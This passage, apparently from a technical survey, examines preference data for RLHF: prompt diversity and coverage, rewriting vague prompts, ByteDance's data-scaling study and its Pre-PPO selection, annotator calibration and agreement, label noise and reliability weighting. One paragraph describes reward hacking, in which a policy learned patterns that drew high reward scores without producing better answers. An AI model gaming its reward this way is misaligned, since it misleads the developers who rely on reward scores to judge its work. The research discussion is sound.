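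Hou's result is limited mainly because the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which of two answers someone preferred. An answer key applies one standard to every question, but human annotators may agree less on new kinds of prompt than on familiar ones, so new prompts could add noise as well as information. When Wang and colleagues trained on millions of forum votes, scores on subjective tests stayed flat, even though each new question made the prompts more varied.

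### Later results with preference labels

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after the text-prediction stage, describes a similar comparison with preference labels. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the answers and trained policies on the resulting pairs with DPO. Policies improved on several benchmarks as the number of unique prompts grew. The researchers also expanded a dataset of 64,000 prompts, with four answers each, from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same answers. The policy trained on the largest version did about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest, and slightly worse on three benchmarks.

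Four answers make six possible pairs, so the largest version used nearly all of them, without any new answers or ratings. The experiment therefore shows that forming more pairs from existing ratings adds little, which fits the earlier finding that InstructGPT's overlapping pairs caused overfitting. It doesn't show what newly labelled answers to the same prompts would add.

Song and colleagues did test this, and got the opposite result from Hou's. They divided a fixed number of answers among many prompts or few, and trained policies either on the full ranking of each prompt's answers or on the top answer alone. A separate reward model then scored the policies' output. With 48,000 answers, the scores were:

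| Prompts × answers per prompt | 1.3-billion-parameter policy, full ranking | Same policy, top answer only | 7-billion-parameter policy, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 57.5 |

More answers per prompt may have helped the policies by giving them better answers to imitate. Song and colleagues suggest instead that more answers make the comparisons clearer, but the small policy's gain was larger when training ignored the comparisons and only imitated the top answer (2.4 points against 1.5). The best of four answers tends to be better than the best of two. If quality is normally distributed, the best of four lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two 0.56.

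That explanation would reconcile the two studies. More prompts would help a reward model, which needs to score answers to unfamiliar prompts, while more answers would help a policy that learns by imitation, which benefits from a better example for each prompt. The results may also differ because the extra answers in Song's data came from two additional models, and a reward model, rather than people, ranked all the answers.

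Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can raise or lower all its scores for that prompt and still fit the comparisons equally well. Some researchers also pair answers to different prompts, which partly limits these shifts. In simulations with a gold reward model as the annotator, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such pairs produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. In *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for generated video, cross-prompt pairs were only about as good as same-prompt pairs. For text, people might struggle to compare answers to very different prompts, such as a recipe and a poem.

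### Covering the right topics

Topic coverage can matter far more than the number of pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models on subsets of four public datasets and tested them on the first version of RewardBench. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the best results on safety at every size, UltraFeedback on chat, and Anthropic's data on reasoning. They report that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's data. Enlarging a dataset often did not improve scores on this broad benchmark and sometimes lowered them, although accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset usually rose, by 2.4 to 4.7 points with each doubling for SafeRLHF.

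Adding more topics doesn't always help. *Tulu 3* compared many prompt mixtures by the average score of the trained policy. Adding a set of real chatbot conversations lowered the average from 61.6 to 61.3 in one mixture but raised it from 61.8 to 62.3 in another that also contained prompts from UltraFeedback. Mathematics and coding prompts written for a range of imaginary users did not improve either skill.

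The evidence that diversity can change how quickly performance improves with more data, and where it levels off, comes mostly from outside preference data. *DIVE* (2026) trained models to use software tools and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Enlarging the dataset without widening the range of tools mainly improved performance on familiar tasks. Adding new tools and new combinations of them led to faster gains, which levelled off later and at a higher level, while gains from new combinations of the old tools levelled off early. In *LIMA* (2023), which trained models to imitate good answers, varied questions from Stack Exchange led to better results than wikiHow's uniform how-to questions. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways.

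### Vague prompts

Some prompts yield poor preference data because nobody could answer them well. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) tried to repair such prompts. Their "rubric" is a checklist for judging prompts, with criteria such as clarity, specificity, completeness and conciseness. It differs from the rubrics that annotators use to compare answers.

The policy wrote two answers to each of 32,000 prompts, and a reward model scored them. If the lower score fell below a threshold, GPT-4o rated the prompt on seven criteria, explained its faults and rewrote it, and the policy answered the new version. This process ran for up to three rounds. After DPO training on the final pairs, an 8-billion-parameter policy had a length-corrected win rate of 18.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.9% after training on the original prompts and 9.0% when weak prompts were removed instead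 of rewritten.

The improvement did not seem to come from making prompts more specific. The researchers correlated the change in each prompt's rating on each criterion with the change in its answers' reward scores. For specificity, the correlations ranged from −0.041 to 0.015, depending on how GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and whether the researchers used the average or the lower of the two scores. For completeness, they ranged from −0.032 to −0.005.

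These figures are weak evidence against specificity in particular, because no criterion correlated strongly with reward gains. The highest correlation, 0.097 for conciseness, accounts for less than 1% of the variation. GPT-4o's ratings may be too coarse to capture what improved. Specific prompts can also be harder to satisfy, so their answers may score lower but provide a more useful comparison. The results don't show whether specific rubrics help annotators.

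Much of the gain seems to have come from having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts, even without the checklist. When it rewrote every prompt once without the checklist, the win rate rose from 11.9% to 16.2%, compared with 19.5% with the checklist. The gain was smaller when a different reward model labelled the pairs: the win rate rose from 11.7% to 13.9%, and results on another benchmark were mixed. In a human check, 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

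### Unlabelled prompts: a million and then five million more

Hou and colleagues also collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy. The reward rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning, but scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then barely improved, so most of the prompts contributed very little. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

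A much larger experiment at ByteDance had a similar result. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a million prompts on mathematics, coding, creative writing and other subjects. They added five million new prompts and trained a policy of about 25 billion parameters on the full set. Its best overall test score was 37.7, the same as with the original million. The score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

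The reward scores explain part of the failure. For most tasks, a reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the two were equally good. The reference was the correct answer where one existed, and otherwise the best of several answers the model had written before reinforcement learning. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5, meaning that the reward model scored the policy's answers as better than the references. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that merely attracted high scores. This is reward hacking, the behaviour behind over-optimisation, and it was more common and more severe at higher scores.

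Their remedy, Pre-PPO, keeps only the prompts on which the policy scores lowest:

1. Score the policy's answers to the new prompts from the first training run.
2. Adjust the scores within each subject, since some subjects have lower scores than others.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts.
4. Add these to the original million and train the policy again from the start.

The second step protects topic coverage by preventing the lowest-scoring subject from filling the selection. The selection is based on difficulty. A low score means that the policy still loses to the reference on that prompt, so it has more to learn, and suggests that it has not found a way to exploit the reward model there.

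The researchers also tried training on coding prompts first, then adding mathematics and finally everything else. On the harder of their two test sets, the results for a policy of about 150 billion parameters were:

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Original million prompts | 34.0 |
| With Pre-PPO | 35.1 |
| With Pre-PPO, and coding and mathematics first | 35.4 |

Most of the gain therefore came from the selection, and changing the order added 0.3 points. In a human evaluation, the two changes together raised the overall score from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01). Scores rose in all five areas tested, but the gain was statistically significant only in science and mathematics (3.9 points, p = 0.04). Nobody ran a human evaluation of Pre-PPO alone.

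The smaller policy performed worse when the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. They conclude that good prompts are scarce. They don't report a comparison with a random 10% of the new prompts, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing prompts with low scores and how much from adding fewer prompts.

Lee and colleagues rewrote prompts with low scores, while ByteDance kept such prompts, but the two scores measure different things. Lee's reward model rated each answer alone, so a low score could mean that the prompt was impossible to answer well. ByteDance's reward model compared each answer with a reference, so a low score meant that a better answer probably existed. A developer who copied Pre-PPO but used scores like Lee's might end up with a collection of broken prompts.

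*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open training recipe, also used only a subset of prompts, because reinforcement learning on the full set from Anthropic's data noticeably damaged coding and other abilities. It used the 75,815 prompts that passed a validity filter.

### Why the two stages respond differently

Only labelled prompts give the reward model new judgments to train on, because it is already fixed by the time the policy is trained on unlabelled prompts. If the reward model overvalues long answers, a policy trained on six million prompts will learn to favour them at least as strongly as one trained on a million.

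Better labelled data can raise the over-optimisation curve that Gao and colleagues measured, while additional unlabelled prompts mostly give the policy more opportunity to move along the same curve. Extra prompts may even worsen over-optimisation if they cover subjects on which the reward model has had little training, because its scores are less reliable there.

ByteDance's results support this explanation. Test scores kept rising throughout training on tasks where a program checked the answer, for example by running the policy's code. On tasks where a reward model compared answers with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where the reward model had only a model-written reference, scores started to fall after about step 2,100. All three kinds of task were trained together, so a shortage of prompts is unlikely to explain why progress lasted longer on some than on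 others.

The researchers also examined how well each kind of reward separates similar answers. They sampled five answers to each prompt and counted the edits needed to turn one into another. For prompts without a known solution, the reward model gave clearly different scores only to answers that differed a lot in wording. Programs that check answers could separate ones that were almost identical. In creative writing, a policy may therefore learn broad habits of style from a million prompts but no finer distinctions from the next five million.

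Even with a reliable reward, the policy seems to need few different prompts within one subject. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Performance improved predictably with the total amount of training. With that total fixed, they could repeat each problem up to 25 times, using only 4% as many different problems, without a significant loss in performance. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted. A repeated problem still provides new training data, because the policy writes new answers each time and each answer gets its own reward.

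Coverage still matters at this stage, because the gains hardly spread beyond mathematics. Tan and colleagues found only slight improvements in coding and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. To improve at legal work, a policy therefore needs some legal prompts and a reward model that can judge legal answers, so a developer would do better to label some legal pairs before adding thousands of unlabelled legal prompts.

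## Training annotators to a common standard

Annotators with a detailed rubric and varied prompts can still produce poor labels if they misapply the rubric. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes annotators who were given written definitions of several kinds of harm. They flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, without working through the steps in the definition. When a conversation fitted two categories, such as financial harm and non-violent crime, they marked only one. The researchers expect better training to prevent some of these mistakes, but they consider it too expensive to retrain everyone whenever the definitions change.

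### Calibration, agreement and accuracy

Annotator calibration means training and checking annotators until they apply one standard in the same way. Three other terms sound similar but mean different things:

- Agreement can be high even if the whole group makes the same mistakes.
- Accuracy is how often labels are right under the standard, which only an answer key from outside the group can show.
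- Statistical calibration is a property of a reward model's probabilities. If the model gives one answer in each of 100 pairs a 73% chance of winning, annotators should choose that answer in about 73 of them. A reward model can pass this test while predicting the choices of badly trained annotators.

### From entry test to adjudication

Calibration usually starts before anyone labels real data. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), applicants to NVIDIA's original HelpSteer project took a training course and completed trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. Degree and experience requirements help select people who are likely to judge well, but don't teach them the project's standard.

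Practice items train annotators to a common standard. Everyone labels the same examples, compares their labels with an answer key and learns the reason for each mistake. For a question about paracetamol and ibuprofen, the feedback would explain that an answer giving an unsafe daily limit of 8 grams is the worse of the pair, however complete the rest of it is.

Some teams have no answer key for the practice items and settle the labels by discussion. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three AI safety experts independently labelled 50 examples as harmful, potentially harmful or safe, then discussed the ambiguous cases until they agreed on all of them. Discussion can expose gaps in the criteria, but the most confident person may also persuade the others, so agreement reached this way is weak evidence of accuracy.

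Once real labelling starts, developers hide test items among the ordinary ones. In the training phase of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large multilingual project, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests. The researchers later asked annotators to explain 28% of their choices in writing and audited the explanations. They removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks, for reasons that included pasting in copied feedback and apparently using AI to write it.

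A few test items are not enough to judge an annotator fairly. Suppose each annotator labels 20 items and the developer removes anyone who gets fewer than 14 right. This rule removes 9% of annotators whose true accuracy is 80% and keeps 25% of those whose true accuracy is only 60%. The test also needs some pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more confident, because pairs with an obvious winner can reveal inattention but not a preference for longer answers.

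Developers can also check an annotator's consistency without an answer key by showing them the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. They also note that this check can miss a person who consistently applies the wrong standard.

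When trained annotators still disagree about a pair, a senior reviewer can decide it, which is called adjudication. If the decision depends on a general point that the guidelines don't cover, the developer can add it to them. Discarding the pair takes less work, but it removes a hard case from the dataset and leaves the gap in the guidelines.

### The agreement that developers reported

OpenAI's summarisation team trained its annotators with detailed instructions and regular feedback, kept them in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened annotators partly on how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Those who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without screening to check the results, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The two groups labelled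 different data, so the figures don't show that screening lowered agreement, but they give no sign that it raised it.

Anthropic did much less to bring annotators to a common standard in 2022, in keeping with its decision to rely on their intuitions. It chose annotators by spot-checking their writing and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. The annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time.

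NVIDIA's datasets are the clearest example of annotator agreement rising during a project. The original *HelpSteer* gave about 200 annotators worked examples for its rating scales, and its vendor, Scale AI, had people review every annotation at least twice. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness ratings initially had a kappa of only 0.465. The researchers then worked with the vendor to settle unclear cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the user's instructions are ambiguous. After this and at least two human reviews of each annotation, kappa reached 0.706. The clarifications probably helped, but the reviews may have raised agreement by correcting labels rather than changing how annotators judged.

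NVIDIA collected preferences for the same answers, with three to five annotators for each pair. They chose from six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and could also reject both responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report how each stage of filtering changed kappa:

| Labels included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| The three most similar for each pair, without the 10% of pairs where even these differed widely | 0.843 |
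| The same, without the 22% of pairs where the average was close to a tie | 0.878 |

Much of this rise would occur even if the annotators were guessing. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three must match, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement on every pair. The 0.878 covers only the labels kept by the filter, so the 0.489 better reflects how the annotators judged. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used the same filter on the labels of more than 6,400 annotators, so its kappa of 0.890 is not evidence of better training either.

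These kappas are not directly comparable with OpenAI's percentages. NVIDIA's kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Two annotators who prefer the same answer with different strength therefore lower kappa much less than two who strongly prefer opposite answers.

High agreement between annotators did not prevent a preference for longer answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The English parts of the dataset had kappas of about 0.90, and the multilingual part had 0.857. The reward model trained on the English parts chose the better of two short answers 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the worse answer was long. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two groups of annotators worked for different vendors and judged answers to different prompts, so annotator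 training may not explain the difference. The researchers do suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgments, because they more often called an answer "better" or "much better", while the other vendor's annotators tended to choose "slightly better".

Calibration also teaches annotators whatever criteria the standard contains, including ones that a later test may not measure. NVIDIA told its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on a test of choosing correct code, below the 66.7% of a model trained only on science questions. The test ignored comments and style, so the annotators may have followed their instructions well despite the model's low score.

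### More labels for each pair, or more pairs

Developers can reduce the effect of mistakes without further training by asking several annotators to label each pair. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If five annotators each independently pick the better answer 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If the two answers are equally likely to be better before the vote, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time and a 4–1 vote 92.7%. A 3–2 vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single label, because two of the votes cancel two others.

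A developer with money for 15,000 labels could therefore buy one label for each of 15,000 pairs, three for each of 5,000 or five for each of 3,000. The rough rule that a label with accuracy q is worth (2q − 1)² of a perfect one gives these totals:

| Labels per pair | Pairs | Accuracy | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 70.0% | 2,400 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 78.4% | 1,613 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 83.7% | 1,362 |

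Spreading the labels across more pairs is better if new pairs cost nothing, and the extra prompts may add value that the rule does not include. But a new pair needs a prompt, two answers and sometimes research by an expert. Under the same rule, three labels per pair are better value once preparing a pair costs about as much as labelling it once, and five are better than three when preparation costs about twice as much as a label.

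OpenAI's summarisation team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. On a subset with repeated labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the annotators' errors had been independent and the researchers always right, agreement would have reached 81%. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and allowing for their mistakes lowers the expected figure to about 78%. The annotators' errors may therefore have been close to independent, although this comparison cannot detect errors they shared with the researchers.

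### When annotators make the same mistakes

The arithmetic changes when most annotators misjudge the same pairs. Suppose that in a fifth of pairs the worse answer is longer and more confident, and each annotator judges these pairs correctly only 30% of the time. Each annotator is right 80% of the time on the remaining pairs, so average accuracy is still 70%.

| Labels per pair | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with misleading pairs | Accuracy on the misleading pairs alone |
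|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 16.3% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Adding labels makes the misleading pairs worse, because a mistake that most people make becomes a mistake in almost every label. Overall accuracy can never pass 80%. Agreement does not reveal this problem. Across the whole dataset, two annotators agree 66% of the time, compared with 58% when errors are independent.

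Now suppose the developer can pay for one of two training courses. A course on careful reading raises accuracy on ordinary pairs from 80% to 90%. A course on ignoring length raises accuracy on the misleading pairs from 30% to 70%. Either course lifts the average label from 70% to 78%, but the results differ in every other way:

| | Careful reading | Ignoring length |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one label | 78% | 78% |
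| Agreement between two annotators | 77% | 66% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 83% | 92% |
| Accuracy with very many labels | 80% | 100% |

The course on careful reading raises agreement by 11 points but leaves the accuracy ceiling at 80%. A majority of five briefly exceeds that ceiling because a few of its labels on misleading pairs are still right by luck. The course on ignoring length removes the ceiling but leaves agreement unchanged, because two people who are each right 30% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 70% of the time. A developer who judged the courses by agreement would wrongly choose the one on careful reading. Only test items with a trustworthy answer key would show the difference.

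### How label noise affects win rates

Calibration is worth paying for only if fewer wrong labels produce a better policy. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested this with simulated annotators in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model to supply the correct labels for both summaries and helpful dialogue. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the reward model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the policy with DPO, and compared its answers with those of the starting model.

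They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so mistakes are most common when two answers are close in quality.
- Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed error to each answer's score before comparing the two.

At the same noise rate, all three did about the same damage. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model with 45% of labels wrong, but did worse than it with 50% wrong, when the labels contained no information.

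The (2q − 1)² rule roughly predicts this accelerating damage. Going from 10% to 20% noise cuts the value of a label from 0.64 to 0.36, like losing 44% of the data. Going from 30% to 40% cuts it from 0.16 to 0.04, like losing three quarters. Training therefore helps most where annotators are least accurate. Reducing noise from 35% to 25% makes each label 2.8 times as valuable, compared with only 1.7 times for a reduction from 15% to 5%. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' labels were noisy, so many real projects could improve a lot.

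These results are compatible with the run by Aouad and colleagues in which noise changed 33.6% of the labels but the growth curve kept its shape. That run added data at a fixed noise level, while the experiments here added noise to a fixed amount of data. Random noise reduces the effective number of labels by the same factor at every dataset size, which lowers a logarithmic curve by a constant amount and leaves its slope unchanged.

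Aouad and colleagues propose a slightly more optimistic theory. Suppose the noise scale in the Bradley-Terry formula equals the standard deviation of gold reward, σ, so that about 27% of labels are wrong. Choosing between two answers using one label then gains 0.36σ, compared with 0.56σ for a perfect label. In their design for large datasets, where random errors average out, this gap shrinks towards zero. For a finite dataset, the gain they can guarantee depends on the amount of noise.

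Neither experiment included errors that bias the labels in the same direction, such as those made when annotators all prefer long answers. The finding that the type of noise hardly matters therefore covers only mistakes that tend to cancel out.

### Removing inconsistent raters

The bluntest way to calibrate annotators is to remove some of them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

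Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people online for *PluriHarms* and had each person rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They gave a question about the weather as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100, and asked people to use their own values for the scores in between. The raters judged prompts rather than pairs of answers, and nobody trained them to apply one standard.

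Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in three steps:

1. They grouped the prompts by type of harm, using labels on which three language models agreed.
2. For each person and each group with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of that person's ratings.
3. They divided this by the average variance of random groups of the same size from the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings vary as much within one type of harm as they do in general.

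They then split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half raises the average rating as well as reducing random noise. The researchers also repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if a majority scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11.

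Those counts are 11% and 7% of the 150 prompts. They total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to be their sum. If so, removing inconsistent raters would have an effect of 11%, which is still substantial.

A more serious problem with the measure is that the prompts on each subject range from harmless to dangerous by design. Someone who gives five prompts about hacking scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous each one is, has a high variance within that subject and counts as less consistent than someone who gives 80 to anything that mentions hacking. The filter may therefore favour people who score the subject over people who judge each request, which could also explain why the remaining raters are stricter.

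Differences between raters may also reflect real disagreement about harm, which is how Li and colleagues treat them. Without known correct labels, the experiment can't show which set of majority labels is better. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call how filtering would affect a reward model an open question.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

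Instead of removing people, a developer can give some of them less influence. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimates how reliable each annotator is without any answer key. It adapts a statistical method from 1979 that alternates between two estimates:

1. From the current estimate of the right label for each pair, calculate how often each annotator chooses the first answer, the second answer or a tie when each of these is right.
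2. From those rates, recalculate the probability of each label for every pair.

The calculation repeats until the estimates settle. An annotator's reliability is then the average share of right labels across the three cases. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose answer A and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B, with no ties and both answers equally likely beforehand. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, or 2.25 in total, while the vote for B multiplies the odds in its favour by 9. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of B, which gives it an 80% probability of being right even though most of the annotators chose A.

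RGPO drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie and weights the others in training by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators and a scaling coefficient of 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 split gets 0.64 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51.

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with DPO and used GPT-4 models to judge its answers on two benchmarks.

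| Labels used for training | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary vote, without the pairs on which annotators felt least confident | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Ordinary vote, with weights for agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates, without the weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Reliability estimates account for most of the gain, but on Arena-Hard, dropping the pairs that annotators said they felt unsure about achieved about half of it without any estimates. RGPO also treats 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and leaves them out, compared with 12% under the ordinary vote. Its benefit probably comes partly from discarding doubtful pairs and partly from choosing better labels for the rest.

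Across two datasets, two policies and three training methods, RGPO raised 32 of 36 benchmark scores and slightly lowered the other four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, a variant of DPO that trained badly on one of the datasets. On that dataset, SimPO alone lowered the Llama policy's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and adding RGPO raised it only to 26.1%.

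The HelpSteer2 dataset had about 1,000 annotators but does not identify them. To apply RGPO, the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as if it were a person, giving six imaginary annotators. Scores still improved, which is hard to explain by knowledge of individual reliability. RGPO may work largely by finding pairs with clear winners.

The reliability scores should be read with caution. RGPO gives MultiPref's 227 annotators an average score of 0.646, while *RE-PO* (2025), a similar method, scores most of them close to 1. Most of RGPO's very low scores are for people who labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

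Reliability weighting also can't correct an error that most annotators share. It estimates both the correct labels and each annotator's reliability from the labels the group gave, so people who follow the majority tend to look reliable. If most of the group favors longer responses, the few who check the facts will disagree with the estimated labels, and their own labels will count for less. Test items with known answers avoid this problem because those answers don't come from the group.

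### From training annotators to a better policy

There is evidence for several separate links between annotator training and a better policy. Agreement rose in HelpSteer2 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, simulated noise lowered win rates, and RGPO improved policies by using existing labels differently. Experiments that vary annotator training alone and then measure the trained policy are very hard to find. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that the effect of annotation quality on later performance can be hard to measure.

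Comparisons between finished datasets are weak evidence about the effect of annotator training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites results for 70-billion-parameter reward models on a hard set of chat comparisons. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%, while one trained on Anthropic's lightly checked data did not pass 60%. But a model trained on the original HelpSteer did not pass 60% either, even though that dataset's annotation process included a training course, an entry test and double reviews. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, and either difference could explain the gap.

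To test the effect of annotator training directly, a developer could divide annotators at random, train only one group, and have both label the same pairs. The developer would then train a policy on each set of labels at two or more dataset sizes and ask outside experts to judge the results. If the trained group's labels gave an equal advantage at every size, that would suggest that annotator training had mainly reduced random mistakes, whereas an advantage that grew with the data would suggest that it had removed errors the annotators shared.

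## Limits in the judgments themselves

Annotator training works only if there is a standard to apply and the annotator is able to apply it. Even careful annotation can reach a ceiling, for any of three reasons:

- People may really differ. When someone tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss", some users would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. The developer should keep each person's label and be ready to give different people different answers.
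- A person may have no stable preference. Two polite replies to "Hello" are about equally good, and an annotator who has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The developer should allow ties or leave such pairs out.
- A person may be unable to see which answer is better. An annotator without a dose table may not notice that an answer gives twice the safe daily limit for paracetamol. This annotator needs a reference, more time or a specialist's help.

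A single label per pair can't reveal which of these is responsible. To find out, a developer can ask several people, ask the same people again later, and have a specialist check a sample. For three invented pairs, the results might look like this:

| Pair | Two people agree | One person repeats the choice | Choices that a specialist confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or secular comfort, with users evenly split | 50% | 100% | No correct answer |
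| Two greetings | 50% | 50% | No correct answer |
| A dose error that each annotator misses 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 10% |

In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) object that developers often treat all disagreement between annotators as error. They cite an analysis of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error, such as a misread instruction, explained less than a quarter of those cases. The rest may not all be real differences of opinion, since unstable preferences would produce the same pattern.

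### Whether agreement is an upper bound

It seems natural that no model could predict experts' choices better than the experts predict one another's. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about research reports, the long documents that AI systems write after searching the web. The researchers recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and the majority decided the label. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa ranged from 0.50 for law to 0.35 for the arts. Some of the disagreement arose because the researchers deliberately made the comparisons hard by keeping only the two best reports on each question.

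The researchers then trained a language model to write a rubric for each question, rewarding it when the rubric gave the preferred report a higher score. On held-out pairs, its rubrics scored the preferred report higher 65.68% of the time, up from 58.54% before training. GPT-5 chose the preferred report about 60% of the time when it judged the reports directly. The researchers call 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels, and attribute most of the remaining errors to ambiguous pairs.

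The rate at which experts agree with each other is not, in general, an upper limit on how often a model can agree with them. Suppose 80% of experts prefer report A. Two experts chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches a single expert 80% of the time and the majority of three experts about 90% of the time. More generally, if a share p of experts prefers A, two experts agree at a rate of p² + (1 − p)². This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of them, which is the rate at which a model matches a single expert if it always picks the more popular report. The agreement rate is therefore a lower limit on the score of an ideal model.

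How much better an ideal model could do depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. These are the two extremes that fit an agreement of 71.4%:

| Experts' views | A fourth expert matches the majority of three | An ideal model matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On every pair, 82.7% of experts prefer the same report | 77.5% | 92.1% |
| Experts all agree on 42.8% of pairs and split evenly on the rest | 71.4% | 71.4% |

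The claimed bound is correct only in the second case. Both cases would produce unanimous votes on about 57% of pairs, so three labels per pair are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. The trained rubric writer is 73% of the way from chance to the lower limit, but only 37% of the way from chance to the higher one.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators followed the same rule with some randomness, and each labelled half of 1,000 training examples. A model trained on these labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, who had a kappa of only 0.16 with each other. The model learned their shared tendency without copying their random mistakes. Because both annotators followed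 the same rule, the result also applies to one person labelling everything twice, so a person's consistency doesn't limit a model's performance either.

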